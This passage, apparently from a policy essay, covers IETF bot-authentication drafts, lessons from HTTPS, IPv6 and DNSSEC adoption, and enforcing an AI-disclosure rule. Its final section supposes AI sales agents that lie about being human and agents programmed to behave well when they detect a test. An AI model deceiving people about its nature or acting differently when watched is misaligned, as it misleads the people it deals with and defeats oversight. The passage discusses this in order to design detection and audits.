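As Flanagan points out, the preferences group doesn't try to authenticate crawlers, and a separate IETF group, Web Bot Auth, has taken that on. It formed in October 2025, and within two weeks several participants were asking what problem it was supposed to solve, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Eric Rescorla worried about anonymous browsing. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer magazine's bot that has to identify itself before checking the prices an ordinary visitor would see. He also thought the scheme might just create a fast lane for well-resourced companies. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations, and one chair acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the group's charter.

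In April 2026 the group went back to examining what people needed and heard competing proposals, according to its agenda (IETF, 2026). Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, later described a way for websites to admit bots and limit their traffic without tying each request to a particular sender. On 1 September the group nevertheless adopted a proposal that identifies senders, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Adoption does not mean that everyone in the group accepts the draft.

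*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft by Meunier and Major (2026) of Cloudflare and Google, describes a scheme for signing agents' requests. An agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address and signs each request with the matching private key. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the signer holds the private key matching the one published at that address. It doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless, and an agent with a bad reputation can move to a new address. Signing is also voluntary. Later versions of the draft spelled out these limits and made the link to a domain name optional, which probably made the scheme easier to adopt.

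The consumer magazine has the same problem as the charity that secretly tests landlords, so even a modest identification scheme faces the disclosure amendment's hardest case. The draft would help with only part of the amendment. It could show the tenant's assistant that a web request came from the removal firm's usual address, but it doesn't cover phone calls, and Meunier and Major leave delegation (whom an agent acts for) to a separate document.

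### HTTPS, IPv6 and DNSSEC

Bucknall and colleagues compare the progress of three internet standards that engineers finished long before most people used them. HTTPS encrypts web traffic, IPv6 provides far more internet addresses than the older IPv4, and DNSSEC lets a computer check that nobody has forged the address it gets for a domain name.

| Standard | Introduced | Adoption | Main obstacle |
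|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | Half of the most popular sites by default in 2017, widespread now | Certificates were costly and hard to install |
| IPv6 | 1998 | About 50% of internet users | It doesn't work directly with IPv4 |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Below 10% | Each adopter gains little until others join |

For years HTTPS was mostly used for payments, where the card industry's rules required it. It spread beyond them with free certificates, the US government's mandate and browser warnings. In July 2018 Chrome began labelling every unencrypted page "not secure", so a shop that hadn't switched to HTTPS looked unsafe to its customers.

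A mandate doesn't always lead to adoption beyond those it covers. In 2008 the US government ordered its agencies to adopt DNSSEC for .gov domains, yet most other domains still lack it. Browsers generally don't show visitors whether a site uses DNSSEC, so a shop doesn't lose customers by not using it. Apple has required iPhone apps to work on IPv6-only networks since 2016, which made the apps compatible but didn't get networks to adopt IPv6. Three cases are too few to show which remedy matters most, particularly since HTTPS got all of the remedies within a few years.

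For MCP, Bucknall and colleagues suggest free automatic checks of servers, warnings in the official software kits about servers that haven't passed, and mandatory certification for important servers. They add that these measures can work only once someone has defined the security feature in technical terms. That is a serious difficulty for the disclosure amendment, because a software kit can't check whether a speaker who claims to be human is one, in the way that a browser can check whether a page is encrypted.

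### Whether only vendors can make a rule work

An amended rule probably can't change what agents do without the companies that train models and maintain software kits. One training decision can change the behaviour of every agent built on a model, and nobody outside the company can make that change. A rule can also fail when the companies that must comply refuse, as happened with Do Not Track.

But vendors often act because someone else insists. Card companies made shops encrypt payments, and browser makers pushed other websites to follow. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers, without asking the AI companies to agree. Each controlled something the other side needed, whether payments, visitors or access to pages. With Do Not Track, browser makers only passed on users' requests not to be tracked. When Safari and Firefox later blocked many tracking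 cookies by default, advertisers lost those cookies whether or not they honored the requests, although some turned to other ways of recognizing people.

One body can also write a rule that another enforces. IETF engineers devised a way for phone companies to sign caller IDs, Congress required it in 2019, and large US carriers had to use it by June 2021. Scam calls continued, partly because the signature confirms the number, not whether the caller is honest. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to obey robots.txt and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable. If the preferences group ever updates robots.txt, its voluntary text could therefore gain some legal weight.

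Vendors have to do much of the work of making rules effective, but the claim that only they can do it is mostly wrong. Who writes a rule still matters, because regulators in a hurry tend to adopt existing text. For example, whoever wrote the successor to robots.txt would also be writing part of Europe's copyright practice.

### Catching an agent that lies

A model vendor could do a lot to enforce the first half of the disclosure amendment by training its models to admit they are AI and closing the accounts of operators who tell them to lie. The company with the human-sounding sales agents would probably then switch to a downloadable model. After that, only its phone carrier, its payment provider and the state could withhold something it needs. Utah already has a law close to the amendment's first half. Since 2024, a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers has had to admit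 it when one of them asks, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

Somebody still has to notice the violation. The tenant who believes the lie won't complain, and software for detecting artificial voices isn't reliable enough to prove that a caller is a machine. Suppose one in ten callers who claim to be human is a machine, and a detector catches 90% of the machines but wrongly flags 5% of the people. Out of 1,000 such callers, it would flag 90 machines and 45 people, so a third of the flagged callers would be human.

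The firm's records are better evidence. If they show that a company with six employees made 200 calls at the same moment, it can't have had a person on each one. A detector's warning might justify a regulator's demand for those records.

The best test is to become the client. The tenants' association could hire the sales agent, have it phone a volunteer, and get the volunteer to ask whether it is a machine and for whom it acts. The association would know both answers already. If the agent lied in 2% of calls, the chance of catching it at least once in 150 calls would be

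1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The company might program its agents to behave well whenever they detected signs of a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars, so the association would need to vary its clients and phone numbers. This method also works only on agents that a stranger can hire, so it wouldn't catch a landlord's private agent.

When one agent hires another, an inspector needs a record of each handover to find out who started the chain. Several companies may therefore hold evidence connecting the woman in hiding to a flat she has just rented. The rule could let each company record only the agent directly before it, and let a court trace the links one at a time. That would slow down an honest investigation, but no single leak would give her former partner the whole chain.
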